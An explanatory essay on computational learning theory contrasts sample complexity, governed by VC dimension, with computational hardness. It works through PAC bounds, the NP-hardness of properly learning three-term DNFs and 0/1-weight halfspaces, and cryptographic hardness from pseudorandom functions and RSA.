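# Sample size and computation in learning: why a class of small VC dimension can be hard to learn efficiently

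## How many examples a learner needs and how long it must compute

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that treats learning from examples as a mathematical problem. In its basic setting, classification, the learner sees cases that a rule has labeled yes or no (whether an email is spam, say) and must produce a rule of its own that labels most new cases correctly. It needs enough examples to tell good rules from bad ones, and enough computing time to find a good rule. A nearly complete theory explains how many examples are needed, using a single number called the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of rules under consideration. No comparable theory exists for computing time. For some families, a few thousand examples are plenty, yet every known algorithm takes astronomically long to find a good rule, and in several cases there is strong evidence that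 no fast algorithm exists.

### The PAC model

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) is the origin of the standard framework. In its present form, the framework has a set of possible inputs, such as all points of n-dimensional space or all strings of n bits. A concept is a function that labels every input 0 or 1, and a concept class C is a set of concepts. The true rule is a concept in C called the target. Each example consists of an input drawn independently from a probability distribution P, which the learner doesn't know, and the label the target gives that input. The learner computes a hypothesis h from m examples. The error of h is the probability that h and the target disagree on a new input drawn from P.

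A learner for C must reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in C and every distribution P over inputs. It is allowed error ε because a finite sample cannot determine a rule exactly, and failure probability δ because no procedure can rule out an unrepresentative sample, such as the same input repeated a hundred times. This is why the model is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given ε and δ. The model needs no assumptions about P because the hypothesis is tested on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

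In Valiant's own version, the learner received only positive examples, along with an oracle that answered whether a given input was an instance of the concept. The learner's hypothesis could err only by rejecting instances of the concept. Valiant also counted a class as learnable only if the learning algorithm ran in polynomial time. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) treated sample size and computation separately. They first proved a theorem about sample size for learning functions that did not even have to be computable, then considered running time.

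### Shattering and the VC dimension

A concept class shatters a set of points if its concepts can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. For example, suppose each concept is an interval on the real line that labels the points inside it 1 and all other points 0. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but they cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right, because an interval containing the outer two also contains the middle one. So intervals have VC dimension 2.

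In these simple cases the VC dimension equals the number of parameters that specify a concept, but the two can differ. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a class built from the sine function sin(θx), which has the single parameter θ. Its VC dimension is infinite, because a suitably large θ can produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

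When a class shatters a set of points, the labels of some points give a learner no information about the labels of the others. Suppose the class shatters 2m equally likely points and the learner has seen m of them. Among the concepts that agree with everything seen so far, exactly half give label 1 to any particular unseen point and half give label 0, so no prediction there does better on average than a coin flip. For a class of infinite VC dimension, the same is true at every sample size, so no learner can PAC-learn it, however long it computes.

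Halfspaces will come up more often than any other class. A halfspace in n dimensions labels a point x with 1 if w·x + b ≥ 0 and with 0 otherwise, where w is a list of n weights and b is a number called the offset. Its boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line when n = 2. The VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1. Blumer and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short.

Halfspaces shatter the set of n + 1 points made up of the origin and the n unit points, which each have one coordinate equal to 1 and all others 0. Given any labelling of these points with +1 and −1, set each weight to the label of the corresponding unit point, and set b to half the label of the origin. At the origin, w·x + b equals b, which has the right sign. At a unit point, it equals that point's label plus or minus one half, so its sign is also right.

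For the other direction, take any n + 2 points x₁, …, xₙ₊₂. There are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, with Σaᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σaᵢ = 0, since these conditions amount to n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns. Label xᵢ 1 if aᵢ is positive and 0 if aᵢ is negative. If a halfspace produced those labels, no product aᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) would be negative, and the products with negative aᵢ would be strictly positive, so their total would be positive. But the total is w·(Σaᵢxᵢ) + b(Σaᵢ), which is zero. So no halfspace produces this labelling, and halfspaces shatter no set of n + 2 points.

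### The sample bounds, and what their proof leaves out

From here on d stands for the VC dimension and n for the dimension of the inputs. The bounds come in two versions. In realizable learning some concept in the class fits all the data, as in the PAC model above. In agnostic learning nobody promises this. The labels may be noisy, or the true rule may lie outside the class, and the aim is to come within ε of OPT, the error of the best concept in the class. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity is

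- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable case,
- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case.

The required sample size grows as 1/ε when a perfect concept exists, because a single mistake then eliminates a candidate, and a candidate with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. When every candidate makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates. A sample of size m estimates a rate only to within about 1/√m, so a precision of ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

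The upper bounds rely on empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the concept in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. In the realizable case, this is any concept that makes none. The argument is simplest for a finite class C. A concept with error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Summing over the class shows that the probability that any such concept agrees with all the examples is at most |C|·e^(−εm), which is below δ once m exceeds (1/ε)·ln(|C|/δ).

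For an infinite class that sum is useless, and even for a finite one it can be wasteful. Halfspaces restricted to n-bit strings form a finite class with at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) members, so counting concepts cannot give a bound better than about n² examples, where the VC dimension gives about n. Blumer and colleagues, building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replace the count of concepts by a count of labellings, and they do it by imagining a second sample of the same size. Suppose some concept with error above ε made no mistake on the first sample. Then, once m is at least 2/ε, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample more than half the time. So it is enough to bound the chance of this lopsided outcome. Pool the 2m points and shuffle them into two halves. The chance that a shuffle puts all of a concept's mistakes, εm/2 of them or more, into the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). And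 on 2m points the concepts differ only in the labels they give, of which there are few: by a result known as Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (2em/d)^d labellings of 2m points once m ≥ d, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The chance that a bad concept survives the first sample is therefore at most

2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

The middle factor grows like a fixed power of m while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product soon becomes tiny. Blumer and colleagues solve for m and find that a learner needs at most the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) examples.

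The proof for the realizable case shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in the class that fits the sample has error at most ε, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks or how. To show that a suitable learning function exists, Blumer and colleagues put the concepts in some order and take the first one that fits, remarking that computability is not their concern at this point. The agnostic proof doesn't cover how to find a concept either. It shows that every concept's error rate on the sample is within ε of its true error rate, so a concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample has true error at most OPT + 2ε.

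These bounds are close to the best possible. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner in the realizable case needs on the order of d/ε + (1/ε)·log(1/δ) examples. The bound for ERM is larger only by a factor of log(1/ε) on the first term. A later, more elaborate learner removes that factor by taking a vote among several concepts. In the agnostic case, the bound for ERM has no extra logarithmic factor.

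### Halfspaces in 100 dimensions

For halfspaces in 100 dimensions, d = 101. With ε = 0.05, and leaving out constants and the confidence term, a learner needs about 101/0.05 = 2,020 examples in the realizable case and 101/0.0025 = 40,400 in the agnostic case. The confidence term for δ = 0.01 adds only about 92 examples to the first figure and 1,842 to the second. The constants matter much more. The explicit formula of Blumer and colleagues gives roughly 130,000 examples for the realizable case, while the best lower bound they cite with explicit constants is 88. The theory determines how the sample size grows with d and ε much better than it determines the number itself, so 2,020 is best read as an order of magnitude.

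Now suppose the learner carries out ERM by brute force. Two halfspaces that label the sample identically are interchangeable, so it need try only one halfspace for each labelling that halfspaces can produce. A formula of the information theorist Thomas Cover counts these labellings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which hyperplanes through the origin can split p points in N-dimensional space, where the points are in general position (any N or fewer of them are linearly independent). Add a new point. If some hyperplane that produces an existing split can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, and the old split gives rise to two. Otherwise it gives rise to one. The splits that double are those produced by hyperplanes forced through one given point, which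 costs one degree of freedom, so there are C(p, N−1) of them. This gives C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and working the recursion down to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 · [ binom(p−1, 0) + binom(p−1, 1) + … + binom(p−1, N−1) ],

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The count is much older than learning theory. Cover and Efron credit the underlying theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to all dimensions.

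Adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every point turns a halfspace with an offset in n dimensions into one bounded by a hyperplane through the origin in n + 1 dimensions, so for n = 100 the formula applies with N = 101. The table gives the results for 2, 10 and 100 dimensions, again with sample sizes of d/ε and d/ε² at ε = 0.05.

| Input dimension | Examples, realizable | Labellings to try | Examples, agnostic | Labellings to try |
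|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 3,542 | 1,200 | about 1.4 million |
| 10 | 220 | about 10^17 | 4,400 | about 10^30 |
| 100 | 2,020 | about 6 × 10^171 | 40,400 | about 8 × 10^302 |

The smaller of the two searches in 100 dimensions covers 6 × 10^171 labellings, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about 10^146 years. Yet halfspaces produce only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^608 possible labellings of 2,020 points, so a halfspace that fits the sample is unlikely to fit it by luck. The sample bound depends on the logarithm of the number of labellings halfspaces can produce, which here is a few hundred, while the time for a brute-force search grows in proportion to the number itself.

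None of this proves that the problem is hard, since another method may avoid the search. In the realizable case, linear programming does. Each example imposes one linear inequality on the weights and the offset, and linear programming, the standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues use this to show that halfspaces are efficiently learnable when the labels are correct. If some labels are wrong, the inequalities typically contradict one another, and the learner must instead find the halfspace that violates as few as possible. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem.

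The table also shows that the difficulty comes from letting the dimension n grow. In the plane, a laptop finishes the whole search in moments. For any fixed n, the number of labellings grows polynomially, roughly as the n-th power of the sample size m. Blumer and colleagues describe how to list the labellings for any class of fixed VC dimension, provided there is a fast test for whether some concept fits a given sample. Their method starts with one point, adds the others one by one, and at each step keeps only the extended labellings that pass the test. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same observation about axis-aligned boxes. At most 2n of the examples determine such a box, so even in the agnostic case a learner can try all subsets of up to that size, in time of about m to a power proportional to n. Hardness in this theory always concerns how the running time grows with n over a sequence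 of classes, one for each n, so it does not directly give the number of seconds a particular problem in dimension 100 will take.

### What counts as efficient learning

A learner is efficient if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input dimension n, the size of the target and 1/ε (formal definitions add 1/δ). The size of the target matters for classes such as logical formulas, where a long formula may reasonably take longer to learn than a short one. The bound deliberately excludes the number of examples supplied. A learner can ignore examples it doesn't need, so a large sample should not justify a longer running time.

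The hypothesis must also be fast to evaluate. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that the definition would otherwise be empty, because a learner could store the raw sample and output the instruction "to label a new point, carry out ERM on the stored sample and apply the result". Training would take almost no time, and the entire search would happen at prediction time. They therefore require that labelling a new point take no longer than the time allowed for training. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that if hypotheses could be arbitrarily slow, every concept class would be learnable with few examples and little training time.

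A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the concept class, while an improper learner may output any rule that is fast to evaluate. This distinction can decide whether a problem is hard. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient proper learner exists for halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1. But each of these is also an ordinary halfspace, so an improper learner can use linear programming to find a good hypothesis with unrestricted weights. The hardness comes from restricting the form of the output, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants good predictions. Hardness against improper learners is more serious because it rules out this workaround. Blanc and colleagues quote Kearns and Valiant's view that, for practical purposes, the status of a class stays unresolved until someone finds a polynomial-time algorithm or proves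 this stronger kind of hardness.

One can also ask only for a weak learner, which predicts slightly better than a coin flip, with error at most 1/2 minus one over some polynomial in n. In the realizable PAC model, this weaker requirement doesn't make more classes efficiently learnable, because boosting can turn an efficient weak learner into an efficient strong one. Boosting runs the weak learner repeatedly on reweighted versions of the data and combines the resulting hypotheses into an accurate one. Because reweighting changes the distribution, the weak learner must work on every distribution, and the equivalence can fail for a learner that works only on, say, Gaussian inputs.

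### P, NP, RP and conditional hardness

Claims that no efficient learner exists rest on assumptions from complexity theory, which sorts yes/no problems by the time they take. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share one, where the colouring is the certificate. RP lies between P and NP. The lecture slides *Lecture 13* define it as the class of problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm always answers no when the answer is no, and answers yes with probability at least one half when the answer is yes. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of instances of A into instances of B, so a fast algorithm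 for B would give one for A. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that RP and NP differ, and hence that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, even a randomised one. Hardness results in learning are therefore conditional. They show that if an efficient learner for a class exists, then RP = NP, or something else follows that experts consider very unlikely. No one can drop the condition without first settling whether RP equals NP, because if it did, ERM would be efficient for almost every class in common use.

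Reducing an NP-complete problem to a learning problem takes an extra step, because a learner uses random examples and guarantees only a small error, while an instance of an NP-complete problem is a single fixed puzzle. Blumer and colleagues use a device from Pitt and Valiant. Suppose the puzzle has been translated into a list of m labelled points such that some concept in the class fits them all exactly when the answer is yes. The learner is then run on examples drawn uniformly from this list, with ε = 1/(m+1). Each point has probability at least 1/m, so a hypothesis with error at most ε must label every point correctly. If the learner returns a concept that fits, which is quick to check, the answer is yes; if it repeatedly fails to, the answer is almost certainly no. The resulting algorithm is randomised because the learner uses random examples and sometimes fails, so these theorems refer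 to RP rather than P. The same device shows that a concept class is efficiently and properly learnable if and only if its VC dimension grows polynomially with n and some randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a concept that fits any given realizable sample.

The device fails against improper learners, which may output a hypothesis from outside the class. Such a hypothesis may fit all m points even when no concept in the class does, and then it gives no information about the puzzle. A better translation is unlikely to close this gap. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, whose 2008 result Blanc and colleagues discuss, showed that proving improper learning hard from RP ≠ NP alone, by certain standard kinds of reduction, would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which is widely believed to be false. Most hardness results for improper learners therefore assume that some problem is hard on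 typical random instances, as cryptography does. A leading example is learning with errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations from random ones. Other results make no assumption but cover only a restricted kind of algorithm, such as statistical query learners, which receive approximate averages over the data and never single examples.

Both kinds of result assume the learner can have any polynomial number of examples. In the closing section of their 1989 paper, Blumer and colleagues wrote that they had not tried to give tight bounds on examples and computing time together. They suggested that there might be general trade-offs, "yet to be discovered", between the sample size that learning requires and the effort needed to produce a consistent hypothesis.

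## Three-term DNF formulas, where the form of the answer makes learning hard

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. A three-term DNF has three ANDs, called terms, for example

(x₁ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅) ∨ ¬x₆,

where the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are bits and ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for AND, OR and NOT. Each term combines literals, which are variables or negated variables, and is true when all its literals are true. A bank that lends to anyone who meets one of three short lists of conditions is using a rule of this shape.

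Learning such a rule takes few examples. A variable can appear in a term plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3ⁿ possible terms and at most 27ⁿ formulas. A class needs at least 2^d different concepts to shatter d points, so the VC dimension is at most log₂(27ⁿ), or about 4.75n. For n = 100 that is 475, and the bound for finite classes from the previous section, (1/ε)·ln(|C|/δ), gives about 6,700 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But an exhaustive search would have to check about 10^143 formulas. Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that no efficient algorithm exists for a learner that must answer with a three-term DNF, unless RP = NP.

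### Turning a graph into a sample

Their proof translates graph 3-colouring, which is NP-complete, into a learning problem. Take a graph with n vertices and m edges, introduce one variable per vertex and build the following sample:

- for each vertex i, a positive example pᵢ with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else;
- for each edge between i and j, a negative example qᵢⱼ with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else.

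Some three-term DNF labels all these examples correctly if and only if the graph is 3-colourable.

Suppose first that the graph has a colouring in red, blue and green. Let the red term be the AND of all variables whose vertices are not red, and define the blue and green terms in the same way. If vertex i is red, then xᵢ is missing from the red term, so pᵢ makes that term true, and likewise for the other colours. For a negative example qᵢⱼ, vertices i and j have different colours, so at least one of them is not red. That vertex's variable appears in the red term and is 0 in qᵢⱼ, so the term is false. By the same argument, the blue and green terms are also false.

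For the converse, suppose some formula T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ T₃ labels every example correctly. Each pᵢ makes at least one term true, so give vertex i the number of the first such term as its colour. Two neighbours i and j cannot have the same colour. If they did, pᵢ and pⱼ would both make the same term T true. T cannot contain xᵢ, which is 0 in pᵢ, or xⱼ, which is 0 in pⱼ. Nor can it contain a negated variable, because that variable would have to be 0 in both examples, and pᵢ and pⱼ have no 0 in common. So T contains only plain variables other than xᵢ and xⱼ. These are all 1 in qᵢⱼ, so the formula accepts a negative example, contrary to assumption.

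A triangle gives the positive examples 011, 101 and 110 and the negative examples 001, 010 and 100. Colouring each vertex differently produces the formula (x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂), which fits these examples because it is true exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1. The complete graph on four vertices, where every pair is joined, needs four colours. Its positive examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and its negative examples are the six strings with two 0s. If a three-term formula accepts all four positive examples, at least two of them must satisfy the same term. A term satisfied by both 0111 and 1011 can contain at most x₃ and x₄, so it also accepts 0011, which is negative. The same argument applies to every other pair, so no three-term formula fits.

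An efficient proper learner for three-term DNFs would therefore let us decide 3-colourability, and RP would equal NP. As in the previous section, we would run the learner on examples drawn uniformly from the n + m points, with ε = 1/(n + m + 1), and check whether its answer fits every point.

Pitt and Valiant prove the theorem for every fixed number of terms that is two or more. Graph colouring can't be used to show hardness for two terms, because 2-colouring a graph is easy. Pitt and Valiant therefore use hypergraphs, in which an "edge" can join more than two vertices, and ask for a colouring in which no edge has all its vertices the same colour. This problem is NP-complete even with two colours. The sample is built as before, and the example for each edge has a 0 for every vertex in that edge.

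### Answering with a 3-CNF

No three-term DNF fits the sample from the four-vertex graph, but a simple formula of another kind does, namely the AND of the clauses (xᵢ ∨ xⱼ), one for each edge. Each negative example violates the clause for its edge, while a positive example has only one 0 and so satisfies every clause. This construction works for any graph, colourable or not, so finding a formula of this kind does not show whether the graph is colourable.

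A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of literals. In a 3-CNF, each clause has at most three literals. Multiplying out any three-term DNF T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ T₃ gives an equivalent 3-CNF, the AND of all clauses (u ∨ v ∨ w) with u from T₁, v from T₂ and w from T₃. If one of the terms is true, every clause contains a true literal. If all three terms are false, each has a false literal, and the clause made of those three is false.

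So it is enough to learn 3-CNFs, and Valiant gave a method for that in his original 1984 paper. (Pitt and Valiant credit Ravi Boppana with the idea of using it here.) The learner starts with every clause of at most three literals, deletes each clause that some positive example violates, and outputs the AND of the rest. It never deletes a clause of the target, because positive examples satisfy the target. Its hypothesis therefore rejects everything the target rejects, including all the negative examples, so the learner doesn't need to look at them. The hypothesis also accepts every positive example in the sample, since the learner has deleted all the clauses that any of them violates.

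With 100 variables there are 1,313,600 such clauses, and any subset of them could be the answer. The richer form therefore costs a great many examples:

| n = 100, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 | Three-term DNF | 3-CNF |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | at most 475 | between 161,700 and 1,313,600 |
| Examples that suffice | about 6,700 | about 18 million |
| Finding a formula that fits | NP-hard | delete the violated clauses |

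The lower figure for the VC dimension of 3-CNFs comes from the 161,700 strings with exactly three 0s. A 3-CNF can label any subset of these strings 0 and the rest 1. For each string in the subset, the formula includes the clause made of the three variables that are 0 in that string. That clause is false on that string and true on all the others, so 3-CNFs shatter all 161,700 strings.

The same strings show that the learner can actually need many extra examples, even if the bound is loose. Suppose the target is true everywhere, as x₁ ∨ ¬x₁ is, and the distribution is uniform over the 161,700 strings. Each example makes the learner delete the clause for that string but not the clauses for the others, so it keeps rejecting every string it hasn't seen. It needs about 480,000 examples to get its error down to 5%, while 6,700 would be enough for an exhaustive search for a three-term DNF. These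 figures are for one particular method, and other fast learners might need fewer examples. The method takes comparatively little computation. Even with 18 million examples, it performs about 3 trillion elementary steps, which takes under an hour at a billion steps a second.

### Halfspaces with weights 0 or 1

Pitt and Valiant's second example is the class of halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1. Under such a rule, an example is positive if it has at least k of the features in a chosen set. In their illustration, something is an elephant if it has at least 5 of 12 features, such as a trunk or big ears.

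Here the NP-complete problem is zero-one integer programming. The input is a list of 0/1 vectors c₁, …, c_s with bounds b₁, …, b_s, and one more 0/1 vector c with a bound B, all vectors having length n. The question is whether some 0/1 vector z satisfies cᵢ·z ≤ bᵢ for every i and also c·z ≥ B. The reduction uses 2n features, so that the first n weights can play the part of z while the other n fix the threshold:

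- The string with n 0s followed by n 1s is positive, but changing any one of those 1s to a 0 makes it negative. So each of the last n features must have weight 1, and the threshold k must be exactly n.
- The string that starts with c and has n − B 1s in its second half is positive. That requires c·z + n − B ≥ n, which is the condition c·z ≥ B.
- For each i, the string that starts with cᵢ and has n − bᵢ − 1 1s in its second half is negative. That requires cᵢ·z + n − bᵢ − 1 < n, which is the condition cᵢ·z ≤ bᵢ.

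The first n weights of any 0/1-weight halfspace that fits the sample therefore give a solution z, and any solution gives a halfspace that fits.

Linear programming gets around this by allowing arbitrary weights, and the richer form requires almost no additional examples. In n dimensions, halfspaces with 0/1 weights shatter the n unit points, since we can produce any labeling by setting k = 1 and giving weight 1 to the points that should get the label 1. Their VC dimension is therefore at least n, while that of all halfspaces is n + 1. By contrast, moving from three-term DNFs to 3-CNFs raised the VC dimension at least 340-fold at n = 100.

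### Allowing a longer DNF

A learner might also output a DNF with more than three terms. The colouring argument still applies, because a k-term DNF that fits the sample gives a colouring with k colours. Learning three-term DNFs in the form of k-term DNFs is therefore at least as hard as colouring a 3-colourable graph with k colours. It has been difficult to determine how hard that colouring problem is. *Improved SDP-Based Algorithm for Coloring 3-Colorable Graphs* (February 2026) cites NP-hardness only up to five colours. The method in *An $O(n^{0.1537})$-Coloring Algorithm for 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) uses a number of colours that grows as n^0.1537, where n is the number of vertices. An efficient learner whose DNFs had fewer terms than that would give a better colouring algorithm.

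Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007), in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*, obtained a stronger result by combining Pitt and Valiant's two-term reduction with a theorem of Dinur and colleagues on colouring hypergraphs. Unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can learn two-term DNFs if it must output a k-term DNF, whatever the constant k. The same holds for three-term DNFs, because repeating a term turns a two-term DNF into a three-term DNF.

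*Hardness of Coloring $2$-Colorable $3$-Uniform Hypergraphs with $\log^{\Omega(1)} n$ Colors* (2026) proves a theorem that, combined with the same reduction, rules out answers whose number of terms grows with n, up to about (log n)^(1/8). This requires the stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems even in somewhat more than polynomial time. The improvement is purely asymptotic, since for a million variables (log₂ n)^(1/8) is only about 1.5.

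The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a large set of AI-generated mathematical results released in October 2026, includes one on the hardness of colouring 3-colourable graphs. Hardness for every constant number of colours would also follow from Subhash Khot's d-to-1 conjecture. For graph colouring, this is a large advance over hardness for five colours. For learning, it gives a more direct proof but not a stronger theorem, because a proof using hypergraphs had already covered every constant number of terms. A result about 3-colourable graphs can strengthen the learning theorem only if the number of colours it rules out grows with n.

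When the number of terms has no fixed limit, the plain reduction cannot rule out answers with n terms, since a DNF with one term per vertex always fits the sample. Alekhnovich and colleagues overcome this with graph products, which combine copies of a graph into a larger one and so widen the gap between graphs that need few colours and graphs that need many. They prove that, unless NP = RP, no efficient learner for general DNFs can answer with a DNF of any polynomial size. This remains true if the learner may answer with an OR of halfspaces, which is a richer form because every AND of literals is a halfspace. Multiplying out the DNF doesn't help either, because a DNF with k terms turns into clauses of k literals, and there are roughly nᵏ possible clauses of that size. For DNFs of polynomial size, the fastest learner that Alekhnovich and colleagues cite takes time exponential in roughly the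 cube root of n, but it does not answer with a DNF. Their own learner does, and takes time exponential in roughly √n.

### What hardness of proper learning leaves open

Each of these theorems rules out an efficient learner that works for every target in the class and every distribution, and gives its answer in the prescribed form. If any of these three requirements is relaxed, the theorem no longer applies. Pitt and Valiant point out that their proofs use particular distributions, so efficient learning may still be possible for natural families of distributions. The form of the answer also matters when people have to read and understand the rule, which Pitt and Valiant give as a reason for wanting short formulas.

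A class can also be easy to learn properly even if it contains a class that is hard to learn properly. Adding concepts to a class never lowers its VC dimension, and never makes it easier to learn when the learner may answer in any form. But adding concepts can make proper learning easier, because the learner may then answer with them too. For example, three-term DNFs are hard to learn properly, but the larger class of 3-CNFs is easy to learn properly.

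An example in the blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification*, which its author got from the language model GPT 5.5 Pro, shows that the hardness may have little to do with prediction. The inputs are clauses of three literals over n variables. Each concept corresponds to a truth assignment and labels a clause 1 if the assignment satisfies it. To fit a sample in which every label is 1, a proper learner must find an assignment that satisfies all the clauses, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. But there are only about 8n³ possible inputs, so an improper learner can keep a table of the most common label for each clause. This works even when the labels are noisy.

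Fitting an AND of two halfspaces to a sample is also NP-hard, by a very similar colouring argument, but Blum (2018) notes in *Computational Hardness of Learning* that nobody knows a richer form that would make this class easy to learn.

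## Pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict

A learner can learn three-term DNFs efficiently if it may express its hypothesis in another form. For some concept classes, no form of hypothesis makes efficient learning possible. The clearest examples come from cryptography, which needs functions that are easy to compute with a secret key but look random without it.

A pseudorandom function family is a concept class with one function f_s for each n-bit key s. Each f_s maps n-bit strings to single bits, and anyone who knows s can compute f_s(x) in polynomial time. A tester who doesn't know s may ask for the value of an unknown function g at any inputs it likes, and then outputs 0 or 1. Either g is f_s for a random key s, or g is truly random, meaning that its values at all 2^n inputs are independent coin flips. The family is pseudorandom if, for every polynomial-time tester,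 the probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases differ by less than one over any given polynomial in n, once n is large enough.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such a family from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Their construction computes f_s(x) by stretching the key s, keeping the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then repeating this on the half it kept for each remaining bit of x. The value of f_s(x) is the first bit of the final string. Pseudorandom generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs.

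The class has at most 2^n members, so its VC dimension is at most n. For n = 128, the bound for finite classes is about 1,870 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But trying all 2^128 keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

### Turning a learner into a test

Valiant pointed out in his 1984 paper that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn almost by definition. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, write out the argument in a general form. Suppose an efficient learner needs m examples and reaches expected error ε when the inputs are uniformly random. A tester can use it as follows:

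1. Draw m + 1 random inputs and ask for the value of g at each.
2. Give the learner the first m inputs with their values, and let it produce a hypothesis h.
3. Output 1 if h predicts the value at the last input correctly, and 0 otherwise.

If g is f_s, the learner is doing the job it was built for, so the tester outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. Now suppose g is truly random. Let α be the probability that the last input already occurred among the first m. If it didn't, its value is a fresh coin flip that has no connection with anything the learner received, and h is right with probability exactly 1/2. So the tester outputs 1 with probability at most α + (1 − α)/2 = 1/2 + α/2. The two cases therefore differ by at least

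1/2 − ε − α/2.

For uniform inputs, α is at most m/2^n, which is tiny for any polynomial m. With ε = 0.05, the difference is about 0.45, so the family is not pseudorandom. A weak learner, with error 1/2 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, still gives a difference of nearly 1/p(n), which is also too large for a pseudorandom family.

Pitt and Valiant's theorem depends on the form of the answer and on specially chosen targets and distributions. Here, the tester uses h only to label one point, so h may have any form that is fast to evaluate. The inputs are uniform, and the target is a typical member of the class. The learner may even choose its own inputs, since the tester can pass them on to g, and the final random input will almost certainly be one the learner hasn't chosen.

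More examples don't help an efficient learner either, until they cover a sizeable share of all inputs and it can look up most answers in a table. About 1,870 examples already contain enough information for a learner with unlimited time to approximate the function well. To reach 5% error with a table, guessing on inputs it hasn't seen, an efficient learner needs about 2.3 × 2^n examples. At n = 128, 10^18 examples would raise α only to about 3 × 10^(−21).

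### An eavesdropper as a learner

This construction shows that circuits of polynomial size are hard to learn, but such circuits can compute nearly anything a computer can in reasonable time. Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended the hardness result to much simpler classes by using public-key encryption.

In a public-key encryption system, Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key to herself. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each pair of ciphertext and message is a labelled example of the decryption function. If Eve could learn that function from examples, she could read Alice's mail. The function has a short description, namely Alice's key.

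In the RSA system, Alice multiplies two large primes p and q to get N, and publishes N together with an exponent e. A number x below N is encrypted as y = x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Alice uses p and q to compute a secret exponent d with y^d mod N = x, and nobody has published a fast way to decrypt from N and e alone. Since a label is a single bit, the learner's task is to predict the last binary digit of x. Alexi and colleagues had proved that anyone who predicts this digit even slightly better than chance can recover all of x, so even a weak learner would break RSA.

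Raising y to the power d normally takes a long chain of multiplications that must be done one after another. To simplify the concept, Kearns and Valiant include the successive squares y, y², y⁴, … (all mod N) in every example, along with N and e. Eve can compute these squares herself, so they don't help her. To decrypt, Alice then only has to multiply the squares selected by the binary digits of d. For example, if p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, then N = 33 and the message 5 is encrypted as 125 mod 33 = 26. The first three numbers in the list of squares are 26, 16 and 25. Because 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice multiplies all three to get 10,400, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 33. A circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically with n can multiply the selected squares, and any circuit that shallow can be rewritten as a Boolean formula of polynomial size.

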